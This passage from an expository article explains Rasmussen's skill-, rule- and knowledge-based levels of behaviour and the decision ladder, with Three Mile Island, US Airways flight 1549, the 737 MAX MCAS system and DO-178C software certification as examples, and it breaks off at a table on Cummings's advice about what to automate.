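# Skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behaviour in the supervision and certification of automated control

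## Skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behaviour

In 1983 Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who worked on the control of nuclear reactors, distinguished three ways in which people control machines. Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised action that runs without conscious control once a person intends it, such as steering a car round a bend. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule or procedure when the person recognises a situation that calls for it, as when a pilot sees an engine fire warning and works through the checklist. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no known rule fits, and the person has to work out a new plan from an explicit goal and an understanding of how the system works.

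The distinction matters most in plants and vehicles that mostly run themselves. In a modern power station or airliner, automatic controls handle the planned operations, while a person sets goals, watches the instruments and steps in when something goes wrong. This is called supervisory control. According to *Engineering Cognitive Systems* (2017), Rasmussen saw automation moving people out of direct control and into supervision, maintenance and planning. He also expected automatic systems to meet situations for which their built-in rules were inadequate, leaving supervisors to work out what was wrong.

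Before a nuclear plant may operate, a safety authority reviews its design, inspects the installation and examines the staff. Aviation authorities do much the same for aircraft and pilots. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a system or a person meets a set standard, and the evidence for it differs considerably between the two. Many automatic controls are deterministic, meaning that they always give the same output for the same input and internal state, so engineers can write down what the control must do in each specified condition and check that it does so. For a human supervisor, the authority relies on training records, examinations and exercises, and accepts that the person may one day have to do something no examiner thought of.

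### How Rasmussen came to the distinction

Rasmussen joined Risø, the Danish atomic energy research establishment, in 1956 and headed its Electronics Department from 1962 to 1987, according to Rouse, Sheridan and Pejtersen's memorial tribute for the US National Academy of Engineering. The department supplied control equipment for other people's experiments, and its staff first worried about whether the instruments would keep working. Kant (2016), in *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*, describes how this concern with reliability came to include the operator. Designers cannot anticipate every rare combination of faults, and backup equipment for the very rare ones may cost too much. An operator can deal with some of these cases by thinking. But operators also skip steps and misread situations, so an estimate of the plant's reliability that left them out would be wrong.

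The first close study of operators' mistakes came from accident reports. In *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, Rasmussen (1969) reviewed 29 serious nuclear accidents from 1959 to 1965. Fifteen happened at reactors, nine at chemical plants that treated radioactive or fissile material, and five in the shielded chambers where staff handle radioactive sources. People had set off roughly three quarters of the accidents, but accidentally using the wrong knob or switch was essential in only three. Most began during non-routine work such as first start-ups, experiments and maintenance. Rasmussen judged that in nearly all of them the operators could have chosen the right action and carried it out if they had known what state the plant was in. The sample was small and he acknowledged that his reading of it involved subjective judgement, but the accidents seemed to result far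 more from problems of diagnosis than from clumsiness. His review of some hundred air accidents suggested the same.

So his group studied diagnosis by asking electronics technicians reputed to be good fault-finders to think aloud while they repaired oscilloscopes, television sets and similar instruments. Over thirty cases, the technicians rarely reasoned from the physics of the circuit. Instead, they made a series of simple checks, replacing parts that often fail and comparing voltages with their normal values. They did this even when obvious clues in the picture on the screen would have led them straight to the fault. It was very hard to break them of this routine, understandably, since it nearly always worked.

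The 1969 paper already sorted the operator's work into four kinds, from unconscious matching of familiar patterns to careful physical reasoning about conditions that the designer had not foreseen. In *The human data processor as a system component*, Rasmussen (1974) tried dividing the work between two processors. A fast, largely subconscious one handles most of it, and a slow, conscious one takes over in unique conditions that call for improvisation. The report opens with the example of the writer Xavier de Maistre, who burnt his fingers on hot fire tongs because his hand went on making toast while his mind was elsewhere.

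*Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* (Vicente, 2001) adds to this record a field study in a conventional power plant and analyses of over 645 reports of human error in the nuclear and aviation industries. Kant stresses that the three categories of 1983 are an engineer's classification and did not come from psychological theory. Rasmussen drew them from accident reports and recordings of people at work, and meant them as an aid to designing control rooms.

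### What controls the action at each level

At the skill level, a person forms an intention and the movement follows automatically. Someone who decides to pick up a glass does not plan the path of each finger. Slow, exact work such as drawing depends on seeing and correcting errors, but most skilled movement is too fast for sensory feedback to guide it. The body instead uses an internal model of how its surroundings behave, and sight and touch mostly serve to keep that model up to date. In experiments where people track a target that swings back and forth, they correct their errors at slow speeds and start to generate the whole pattern somewhere between half a cycle and one cycle per second. At this level, people respond to their surroundings only as patterns in space and time, and they generally cannot describe how they perform the skill or what information it depends on.

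At the rule level, a stored rule combines such routines into a sequence. The rule may come from experience, a colleague, a written procedure or earlier problem-solving. The person can normally state the rule, but the goal often goes unstated. A familiar situation triggers the rule, which has lasted because it worked before; Rasmussen wrote of the survival of the fittest rule. Such a rule contains knowledge about the plant, but only in the form "in this state, do that". It remains reliable only while the plant behaves as it did when the rule worked.

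People also change their rules without telling anyone. Taylor and Rasmussen (1976), in *Notes on human factors problems in process plant reliability and safety prediction*, give the case of a power-station operator who is instructed to disconnect the load if the frequency meter reads below 58 cycles per second, to save the generator. If every such reading the operator has seen came from a faulty meter, the operator may reasonably start recalibrating the meter instead, and one day lose a generator. This happened during the American blackout of 1965. Anyone who had calculated the operator's reliability from the written instruction would have used a rule the operator no longer followed.

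At the knowledge level, the person has no rule to fall back on and has to state the goal explicitly. He or she thinks of possible plans and tests them against the goal, either by trying them on the real system or, more safely, by predicting their effects. Prediction requires a mental model, a representation of how the parts of the system work and affect one another. The goal and the model together now control the person's behaviour. People who know a plant thoroughly spend most of their time at the other two levels, as the Risø technicians did, while newcomers reason from first principles all day, so "knowledge-based" does not mean "expert".

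### Signals, signs and symbols

In Rasmussen's terms, the same instrument reading can be a signal, a sign or a symbol, depending on the level of behaviour. A signal is a continuous quantity that a person tracks. A sign is a cue that sets off or modifies a rule. A symbol stands for a concept, such as flow or pressure, that the person can reason with.

Rasmussen explained signals, signs and symbols with one dial, a flowmeter on a pipe with a valve in it. When an operator wants to hold the flow steady, they watch the needle's distance from the set point and continually adjust the valve to close the gap. The needle is then a signal, with no meaning beyond its position. When the operator instead checks the dial to decide what to do, the needle is a sign, and they can respond to it without thinking about the water. If the valve is open, a needle at the set point means all is well, and a needle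 away from it means "adjust the flow". If the valve is closed, the needle should rest at zero, and the customary response to a reading slightly above zero is to recalibrate the meter.

Suppose the operator has recalibrated the meter and the needle still stands above zero with the valve shut. The usual response has failed, so the operator has to treat the reading as information about a flow and ask where water could be going, perhaps through a leak. The dial itself has not changed since the operator thought it was badly adjusted, but the operator now uses it as a symbol.

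Rasmussen held that whether a person reads a display as a signal, a sign or a symbol generally depends on that person's intentions and expectations, whatever the display's form. A designer or certifier therefore cannot tell from inspecting a dial whether an operator in an emergency will read it as a sign or as a symbol. Rasmussen added that people find it hard to shift from one way of reading to another. *From Rasmussen to Moylan*, a January 2026 post about software dashboard design on the personal blog Surfing Complexity, offers everyday examples: the height of mercury in a thermometer as a signal, a red traffic light as a sign, and a computer's error log as symbols. These are easy to remember, but they suggest that displays can be classified by appearance alone.

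### Three Mile Island

His evidence for that difficulty was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, attributes the accident to failed equipment combined with operators who at times could not understand the reactor's condition. The core gradually lost its cooling water and partly melted.

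Two of the control room operators, Edward Frederick and Craig Faust, later testified to Congress in hearings printed as the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs' *Accident at the Three Mile Island Nuclear Powerplant*. Frederick spoke about the gauge for the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole circuit held. The level was high, so Frederick concluded that the circuit held too much. But water was escaping through a valve stuck open at the top of the tank, and the level rose while the circuit as a whole ran short.

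Frederick told the committee that he had used the emergency procedure to interpret the gauge, and that the procedure covered only the accidents the designers had planned for. In other accidents, he said, the indications were insufficient and could lead an operator to wrong inferences. In Rasmussen's terms, he was reading the gauge as a sign, and the rule attached to that sign was valid only for a plant without this particular leak.

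In the more telling of the two testimonies, Faust described a crew that was trying to find the right procedure and had several candidates. He said of the procedure that would have covered what was happening, "It has not been written, in fact." The operators kept looking for it anyway. Rasmussen quoted the testimony to illustrate how hard people find it to stop searching for a rule that does not exist.

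Following a written procedure was part of what went wrong. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the crew correctly restored feedwater to the steam generators by opening the block valves (the shut-off valves of the auxiliary feedwater pumps), which took minutes. The emergency procedure they followed for loss of coolant, however, listed misleading symptoms for the state the plant was in and contained incorrect actions.

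### What reasoning about a plant requires

To get beyond the procedure, the crew would have needed to think about the cooling circuit as a whole, but a large plant has too many parts for anyone to keep in mind at once. Rasmussen found from recordings of people at work that they cope by changing how they describe the system. He arranged these descriptions in an abstraction hierarchy. The top level is the system's purpose, such as producing power safely. The next is the balance of mass, energy or information that the purpose depends on, followed by standard functions such as cooling and feedback control, and then the working of particular pumps and valves. The bottom level is physical form, which covers what the parts look like and where they are.

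Someone reasoning about a fault has to move both up and down between levels of description. The reasons a part should behave in a certain way are found at higher levels, since a pump should run because the core needs cooling, while the causes of its failure are found at lower ones, in a worn seal or a jammed valve. A puzzling gauge reading may make sense after moving up a level and checking whether as much water is entering the circuit as is leaving it. This check can be made even if nobody foresaw which valve would stick.

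Rasmussen and Lind (1982), drawing on event reports and control room studies, found that operators moved between these levels according to what they thought the situation demanded. They wrote that in an emergency the operator's task is to design a suitable control strategy. Engineers do this kind of work over months, with colleagues to check it, but the operator has to do it on the spot.

### The levels describe a way of controlling, not a task

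All three levels are usually at work together. A driver on an icy road steers by skill, slows for a junction by rule and may also be working out whether the hill ahead is passable. The conscious levels can also adjust the skilled one in a general way. A thought such as "be careful now, the road is slippery" changes how a person drives without specifying any movement. The operators at Three Mile Island also worked at more than one level. Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* describes how training had made their initial emergency actions almost automatic. They were soon debating which procedure applied.

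Practice moves a task from one level to another. Rasmussen compared his levels with the phases of learning described by the psychologist Paul Fitts. A beginner first thinks the task through, then learns to associate situations with responses, and finally performs the task without attention. The border between skill-based and rule-based behaviour is therefore blurred, and it shifts with the person's training and attention.

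An operator's duties therefore cannot each be labelled as skill, rule or knowledge. To find out what state a plant is in, one operator may recognise a symptom at once, another may look the symptom up in a table, and a third may work out the state from how the plant functions. Rasmussen drew these alternatives as short cuts across a diagram called the decision ladder. The outward result could be the same in all three cases.

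This distinction matters when estimating an operator's reliability numerically. The usual method in the 1970s was to break a job into small elements, look up how often people fail at each, and adjust the figures for factors such as stress and fatigue. Taylor and Rasmussen objected that an operator who does something every week does it by direct association, whereas one who meets the same demand once, in an emergency, has to think it through. They wrote that failure rates collected from the weekly task have no relation to the chance of failure in the emergency, and that adjusting for stress cannot correct this because the operator is using a different mental process.

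### Why the knowledge level is hard to test

Rasmussen closed his 1983 discussion with remarks about method that bear directly on certification. He observed that skill-based and rule-based performance are the easiest to evaluate by experiment and to model with numbers. Knowledge-based performance is difficult to evaluate or model in these ways.

With practice, a person adapts so closely to a task that a model of their performance is largely a model of the task. An engineer who knows how an aircraft responds can predict fairly well how a competent pilot will hold it level. In an unfamiliar situation, what a person does depends on their experience, training and preferences, so two competent people may approach it differently. Rasmussen thought that the most useful model for these situations was a qualitative one that could predict which kind of behaviour a situation would call up and where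 the limits of that behaviour lay. He also warned that people, and computer programs written to imitate them, may do well on many problems without revealing much about how they work, and that their failures are more informative.

Unforeseen disturbances are also hard to observe well. Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen (1981), in *Notes on human performance analysis*, compared what researchers can learn from real plant events with what they can learn from simulators. In a simulator, the experimenter knows which disturbance is coming and can prepare the cameras, computer logs and interview questions. In a real event, nobody knows beforehand when to record or what. The good data therefore come from disturbances that somebody has already thought of, though these can still surprise the operators and so provide a usable test of their reasoning.

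In their 1976 notes, Taylor and Rasmussen concluded that a new plant design without a long record from similar plants is acceptable in principle only if systematic analysis can verify its performance targets. Analysis can quantify human reliability only where the operator carries out practised routines, each started by a clear cue from the plant. It cannot directly predict reliability in what they called more complex and "freerunning" tasks. But if the effects of an action are reversible and the operator checks the result by a predictable procedure, analysis can predict the outcome without predicting the operator's reasoning. A protective system can serve a similar purpose by monitoring a critical quantity and bringing the plant to a safe state when that quantity goes out of bounds, whatever the cause. The system's reliability then puts an upper limit on the probability of the accidents it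 guards against.

Rasmussen was writing about people, but his terms also apply fairly well to machines. A controller that responds to each recognised condition in a fixed way operates at the rule level. A controller that is given a goal and a model of the plant, and works out a plan nobody programmed, would operate at the knowledge level. Could an authority certify the second kind of controller as reliably as the first?

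The question can be whether a flexible system would do the right thing as often as one that follows rules. In situations that a good rule covers, a flexible system is unlikely to do better than the rule, and may well do worse if it reasons everything through. Where no rule fits, a rule-follower either does nothing useful or applies the wrong rule, as the crew did at Three Mile Island. The comparison therefore depends on how often unforeseen situations arise, how much harm they do, and how often reasoning succeeds in them.

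The question can also be about evidence. An authority has to make its finding before an emergency happens, using whatever assurance is available, that is, the evidence and argument that justify confidence in the system. A flexible controller might be very reliable without anyone being able to demonstrate it, because the situations in which its flexibility matters are missing from every list of test cases. With a fixed rule, engineers may verify beyond reasonable doubt that the controller follows it, but the rule may still be wrong for the state the plant is in.

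## How the three levels fit the stages of control and decision

Rasmussen's decision ladder is a diagram of the steps an operator may take between noticing that something needs doing and doing it. He drew the first version for his 1974 report. Later writers mostly copied the one in his *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (1976) or cited his 1986 book, *Information Processing and Human-Machine Interaction*.

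The ladder grew out of recordings of operators thinking aloud while they started up thermal power stations. The recordings were hard to work with because the operators said what they now knew, for instance that the boiler was ready, and what they would do next, but rarely explained how they had worked anything out. Rasmussen put these "states of knowledge" in the order in which a novice would have to reach them, and described skilled operators as making leaps within that order. He admitted that the result was very idealised.

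### Up one side and down the other

Suppose an alarm sounds in a power plant because a cooling circuit is getting too hot. The first step on the ladder is activation, when the operator becomes aware that something needs attention. Experienced operators often don't need the alarm. They may know it is time to act from the click of a relay, the noise of a chart recorder or a slight change in how the plant responds.

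The second step is observation. The operator reads temperatures and flows to find out what is going on, but only some of them, because nobody can take in the whole panel. The third step, identification, is to work out what state of the plant explains the readings. In this case, the circuit may be taking in more heat than it carries away.

At the top of the ladder, the operator evaluates that state against the plant's goals. Overheating may reduce efficiency, damage equipment or interfere with other work, and the best response to one of these problems may make another worse. The operator then has to decide which goal comes first, partly by judging how much cost and risk the plant's owners would accept. The outcome is a target state, such as running at lower power.

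On the way down, the operator plans by first choosing a task, meaning a change in operating conditions that will bring the plant to the target state, such as reducing the heat supply. The operator then chooses a procedure, which turns the task into a sequence of valves and switches, and executes it by operating them.

An operator can identify the plant's state well enough to act without finding the broken part. Rasmussen pointed out that an operator can correct a heat imbalance by lowering the power, whether the cause is too much input, a change in load or too little coolant. The operator can look for the faulty component later, when the plant is stable and there is less time pressure. How far someone must reason therefore depends on their goal, and in an emergency a fairly crude diagnosis may be enough.

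### The shortcuts

Trained operators rarely go through every step of the decision ladder. Naikar (2010), in *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, traces the path that each level of behaviour takes through it. Skill-based behaviour runs straight across the bottom, from activation to execution, as when a driver brakes on seeing brake lights ahead. Rule-based behaviour goes part of the way up and then cuts across to the other side. Knowledge-based behaviour follows the whole ladder, up one side and down the other.

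Rules can let an operator skip stages at different points in the decision process. The operator may see a learned cue on the panel and know at once which switch to throw. If the cue is less direct, the operator may first identify the plant's state and then look up the procedure for it. Or the operator may recognise how far the state is from normal and skip considering goals, but still have to plan what to do.

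Some of these shortcuts happen because people perceive more than the instruments display. A skilled operator looks at a set of dials and sees "ready for start-up" without consciously reading any of them. Other shortcuts come from association, when a familiar state brings a familiar task to mind. People also start partway through the stages. In Rasmussen's recordings of a boiler start-up, the operator often began by feeling that it was time for a particular task. He then checked whether the plant was in the right state for it, carried out a practised routine and checked whether it had worked.

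According to Rasmussen, people reason through a step in detail only when they notice that they are uncertain. Otherwise they accept what they think they know and either stop there or leap ahead, so an operator who is confidently wrong may never reach the knowledge level. Readings typical of one plant state can also occur in another, as the high pressurizer level did at Three Mile Island. Rasmussen therefore wanted displays that would make operators doubt their first interpretation in rare, critical situations and then help them think.

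Rasmussen also expected that, in a well-designed plant, the more dangerous an event is, the less often the operator will have to deal with it. Operators handle frequent tasks by habit, and their mistakes in these tasks do little harm and can often be reversed. Designers write instructions for tasks that are too rare and too important to leave to habit. Operators have to improvise when several faults coincide in a way that nobody foresaw. Rasmussen inferred this from what good design ought to produce, and he gave no counts of events. If he was right, the worst cases depend on improvisation, which is the hardest behaviour to test.

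### Dividing the steps between people and machines

The decision maker on the ladder may be a person or a computer. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, treated the control of a hazardous plant as joint work by its designers, its operators and its automatic system. Years in advance, the designers analyse a set of possible accidents, decide what the plant should do in each, and either build in an automatic shutdown or write an emergency procedure. In effect, they work through the steps of the ladder so that the control room can take a shortcut.

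This works well while the operators and the automatic system have separate jobs, but less well when operators must also watch the system and override it if it fails. To judge when to override a protective device, they need to know why the designers put it there, but manuals mostly explain how the equipment works. Rasmussen and Goodstein observed that the reasons behind a design tend to stay in the minutes of project meetings, or with an engineer who has since moved to another job.

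In a chapter on research needs for robots in space, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the person's part in supervisory control to managing a subordinate who reports back on progress and difficulties. Researchers had found in the 1960s that supervisory control helped with remote manipulators, which are difficult to control directly by hand because the signal is delayed.

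*Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, a summary of Sheridan's later account, lists the supervisor's five roles in the order they occur: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. An airline pilot plans a route, enters it into the flight computer (teaching), watches the aircraft follow it, changes the instructions or takes over when a storm gets in the way, and remembers the experience for the next flight. These roles don't match the steps of the ladder one to one, because they cover a whole operation and the ladder covers a single response. A supervisor usually has time to work through the whole ladder when planning, but may not when intervening, and may then be starting from the bottom.

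In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sought to help designers decide which functions to automate and to what extent. They distinguished four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. They expressed the extent of automation on a ten-point scale, adapted from one that Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles.

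At point 1 on the scale, the person decides and acts without help. At 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at 3 it narrows them to a few, and at 4 it suggests one. At 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From 7 upwards it acts without waiting for approval or a veto. At 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at 8 it does so only if asked, and at 9 only if it decides to. At 10 it ignores the person.

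A system can score differently at each stage. The collision-avoidance equipment in many airliners automatically detects nearby aircraft and calculates their paths. It then recommends a single manoeuvre, which the pilot usually flies. It would score high on acquiring and analysing information, about 4 on deciding, and low on acting.

This scale and Rasmussen's levels both run from low to high, but the scale measures how much authority the computer has, while Rasmussen's levels concern how a person or machine arrives at an action. A lift that runs without an attendant is near the top of the scale, though it follows fixed rules. A program that works out a novel plan and then waits for approval would be at 5. A certifier can infer from a high score that the machine's errors may go uncorrected, but not whether an engineer can list in advance what the machine will do.

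In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models of this type may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems. They wanted researchers to spend less time on artificial laboratory tasks and more on the problems that designers of real plants face. Their warning is fair when the scale is used to predict performance, but the scale is still a convenient way to specify who should do what.

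### Where stages and levels part

In ordinary work by experienced people, each stage corresponds reasonably well to one of Rasmussen's levels, but every stage has exceptions.

| Stage | Steps on the ladder | Level that often fits | The same stage at another level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Activation, observation | Skill: attention goes to the right instrument without deliberate thought | Knowledge: choosing a measurement that would tell two possible faults apart |
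| Analysing information | Identification, prediction of consequences | Knowledge: tracing causes and effects through the plant | Rule: matching symptoms to a list of known faults |
| Deciding | Evaluation against goals, choice of task and procedure | Rule: a recognised state calls for a known procedure | Knowledge: settling a conflict between production and safety |
| Acting | Execution | Skill: practised movements | Rule: setting unfamiliar switches one by one from written instructions |

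Identification shows the difficulty best. Rasmussen listed several ways an operator can identify a fault: compare the readings with patterns learned earlier, trace the fault through the layout of the plant, follow a chain of cause and effect, or guess and then test the guess. Comparing patterns is close to following a rule, while the other methods may require a good deal of reasoning. All of them can produce the same diagnosis, and an operator may use more than one on the same fault.

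Naikar explains that the ladder represents what has to be done, independently of how it is done and by whom. A specification in which "the computer identifies the fault and the operator chooses the response" therefore leaves out much of what a certifier needs to know. The computer might be looking the fault up in a table or testing hypotheses against a model. The certifier would need very different evidence for each method, even if both gave the right answer in every test.

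### US Airways flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 struck a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet, about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York, and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

The A320's control system handled part of the flying. Its computers take commands from the pilot's stick, move the control surfaces and limit any command that would stall the wings. This continuous correction is the machine counterpart of skill, and it worked until the aircraft reached the water. The system needed electrical power, and Sullenberger had started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, within seconds of the bird strike and before anyone opened a checklist. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated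 the accident, credited this early step with keeping the stall protection available.

First Officer Jeffrey Skiles meanwhile worked through the checklist for the failure of both engines. The checklist was a rule that fitted the fault but not the altitude, because Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, where a crew has time to try several restarts. Skiles got through about a third of it. The engines were too badly damaged to restart, and the crew never reached the later items on preparing the aircraft for ditching.

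That left the captain to decide where to land. He had identified the loss of thrust almost immediately, and the hard part was choosing a goal, at the top of the ladder. Air traffic control offered runways at LaGuardia and then at Teterboro in New Jersey, but Sullenberger judged that he could not reach either, and falling short would have meant crashing in a densely populated area. He gave up the goal of reaching an airport and settled for a landing that people could survive. In the Board's simulations, pilots who turned at once could sometimes get back to a runway, but the attempt failed when investigators added 35 seconds for recognising the problem and deciding what to do. The Board concluded that landing on the river had offered the best chance of survival.

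Not all of this was knowledge-based behaviour. An experienced pilot can judge partly by eye whether a glide will reach a runway. Sullenberger also considered one option at a time and dropped it if it looked unworkable. This resembles what the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues found in over 150 interviews with fire commanders, tank platoon leaders and other experienced decision makers. As Naikar describes their findings, such people rarely compare alternatives. They recognise the type of situation, think of a typical response and imagine how it would turn out. Sullenberger could not settle the change of goal with a checklist, and he relied heavily on practised judgement to make it.

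### Four classes of automation failure

van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, apply Rasmussen's levels to the automation itself. They class an autopilot's continual adjustments as skill. They judged that the automation they considered had no real equivalent of the knowledge level, so designers and users have to supply the reasoning.

Their main example of automation at the rule level is MCAS, the system on the Boeing 737 MAX that contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2019. It was meant to push the nose down when the aircraft was close to a stall. If a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle while the autopilot was off and the flaps were in, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds, and repeated this for as long as the conditions held. On both flights the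 sensor was wrong. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that a person watching the same signal would have noticed that the aircraft had been climbing and accelerating normally since take-off, and concluded that the sensor had failed. Boeing responded by adding rules. The revised system also requires the two angle sensors to agree to within 5.5 degrees, and acts only once in each episode.

The first of the four classes is basic failures, which resemble a slip in a skilled action. The automation attempts the right action, but a sensor, data link, motor or power supply fails. On Qantas flight 72 in 2008, the aircraft's electronics sent some data with the wrong label, and the checks meant to catch the resulting brief errors missed them. Even this example is only partly a basic failure, since a better-designed check would have stopped the errors.

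In a design failure, everything works as the engineers intended but the result is still bad, as when a person applies a rule in the wrong situation. When a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, a device opened the cockpit door as designed because cabin pressure had fallen, and the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. Designers are more likely to foresee such effects in what van Paassen and colleagues call a closed system, such as a lift that moves in an empty shaft and stops at a fixed number of floors. Such effects are harder to foresee for a car in street traffic, which can meet almost anything.

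Coordination sometimes fails between the automation and the person using it. Some cars brake suddenly for an obstacle that isn't there, and the driver, who is supposed to correct the car's mistakes, has no quick way to override the brakes. Pilots can lose track of which mode an autopilot is in because the conditions for switching between modes are complicated and hard to see.

A systemic failure comes from several functions interacting. On a Turkish Airlines flight that crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, the automatic throttle reduced power as if the aircraft were about to touch down, while the autopilot held it on its descent path. The aircraft lost speed and stalled.

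Only the first two classes correspond closely to Rasmussen's levels, and the boundaries between all four are loose. MCAS alone involved a failed sensor, a rule that worked against its designers' purpose, and a systemic failure. The failed sensor also fed the captain's altitude and airspeed displays and several warnings. Boeing had expected pilots to treat a failure of MCAS as runaway trim, for which they had a checklist. But by the time MCAS began to push the nose down, the pilots were already dealing with conflicting instruments and a series of alarms, each with its own possible procedure. Van Paassen and colleagues compare making sense of such a cockpit to debugging a program, which is different from looking up the right procedure.

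## First position: certify fixed rules and leave the unforeseen to people

The first position is that engineers should automate only what they can specify in advance and leave the rest to trained people. Its supporters can admit that a rule may be wrong for the situation, because their argument is about how well a controller can be checked. Once an authority has checked a controller against its written rules, the finding holds for every copy until somebody changes the design. If a rule turns out to be bad, investigators can find it and the manufacturer can correct it across the whole fleet, as Boeing did with MCAS. Nobody has an equally good way to check a controller that works out its own plan.

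People have no specification either, but authorities have examined pilots and plant operators for decades and have a long record of how they perform. The position also restricts automation less than it may seem to, because most of a flight or a control-room shift is practised or procedural work, which machines can do. It excludes machines only from the rare events for which nobody has a rule. If Rasmussen was right about well-designed plants, those are the events in which a mistake does the most harm.

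### How software gets approved for an aircraft

Civil aviation has worked this approach out in great detail. Most companies seeking approval for airborne software follow DO-178C, which two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, published in 2011. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes it as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one, though a company that chooses it has to follow it in full.

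The process starts with safety engineers rating each function by how severe the effects of a failure could be. The rating sets the software's level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a NASA study of the reasoning behind the standard, Holloway counts 71 objectives that developers must meet at level A, 69 at level B, 63 at level C and none at level E. The top three totals are close because much of the extra rigour at level A comes from stricter testing and independent checking.

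For a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system, the target is a probability below one in a billion per flying hour. Harper, in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, written in 2000, sets out where the figure comes from. Large aircraft had about one fatal accident per million flying hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. If a new aircraft has about a hundred possible failures that could each cause an accident, each one may contribute only a hundredth of that tenth:

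(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flying hour.

Harper noticed that this calculation assumes a manually flown aircraft. The other nine tenths of accidents came from human error, weather and similar causes, and pilots remain responsible for those under this argument. The calculation therefore already assumes the division of labour that the first position recommends.

Next, developers write requirements. If an aircraft needs to warn pilots who are about to land with the wheels up, a software requirement might read, "Sound the horn when the height is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked down." Reviewers check that this covers everything the aircraft's designers asked for and adds nothing else. They can do so only because somebody could specify beforehand which conditions call for the horn. Nobody could have written a comparable requirement for the captain of flight 1549. "Find the most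 survivable place to come down" is a goal, and a reviewer can't tell from it which output is right for a given set of instrument readings.

Developers then trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, a guide from a company that sells requirements software, calls this bidirectional traceability. Tracing in both directions exposes requirements that nobody implemented and code that meets no requirement. This works only if particular parts of the program correspond to particular parts of its behaviour.

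Testers derive their tests from the requirements, not the code. For the horn, they might set the height to 501 feet with the gear up and expect silence, then lower it to 499 and expect the horn to sound. They also feed in faulty readings, because certification covers failed equipment and invalid inputs as well as normal operation, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. Testers must know the right result of each test before they run it.

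Finally, the developers measure coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the program. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The horn has two conditions, so three tests are enough: one with the aircraft low and the gear up, one in which only the height differs, and one in which only the gear differs. With ten conditions, the minimum is usually eleven tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024. This reduction is possible only if the developers can find the decisions in the code and see what each one depends on.

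Holloway points out that software can be correct even if the tests missed some of its statements. He classes coverage as a reason for confidence in the argument that the software is correct. Of the 71 level A objectives, he counts 36 as reasons for confidence, 21 as part of the argument itself, and 14 as context.

A neural network is hard to certify this way. It is a program that turns inputs into outputs using a large set of numerical weights, which a training process adjusts on examples. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain the difficulty in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The network's behaviour comes from the training data, so nobody has written it out as requirements, and engineers can't trace a particular weight to a requirement. Every input also exercises all the neurons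 to some degree, so a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage, and the measure can't distinguish a good set of tests from a poor one.

The record of conventional software is the best evidence for the first position. When Holloway wrote, soon after DO-178C came out, nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. Software had also helped to prevent accidents, with ground proximity warnings nearly eliminating crashes in which a working aircraft flies into terrain. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) likewise found no serious incident that investigators had traced to faulty software. Some incidents, however, resulted from faulty requirements for systems implemented in software, and DO-178C does not cover those requirements. The later 737 MAX crashes are of this kind, since MCAS did what its designers had specified.

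It is harder to say how much credit the process deserves, because airliners also have backup systems and pilots who step in. Holloway observed that the standard gives little or no rationale for its objectives, so it is hard to know why it has worked or to predict that it will keep working. Rushby made a similar point about new kinds of system, to which the historical record may not apply.

### Cummings on what to automate

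DO-178C governs how engineers show that software is correct, but not which tasks to give it. Mary Cummings, an engineer then at Duke University and MIT, used Rasmussen's levels to address that question in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014). She had spent more than a decade trying to get engineering students to think about the human operator early in a design. She found that many engineers saw the operator as a disturbance to remove, and that Rasmussen's levels were the best way to get them to reconsider.

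Cummings added uncertainty and a fourth level, expertise, to Rasmussen's scheme. Uncertainty comes from surroundings nobody can fully predict, from failing sensors, and from the variable behaviour of people and of some algorithms. A person gains expertise by using knowledge in very different conditions, so a pilot who has dealt with many failures over thousands of hours is more of an expert than one who has flown the same hours uneventfully. Cummings drew the four levels as a continuum along which uncertainty rises and the advantage passes from computers to people.

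| Behaviour | Cummings's advice in 2014 | One of her examples |
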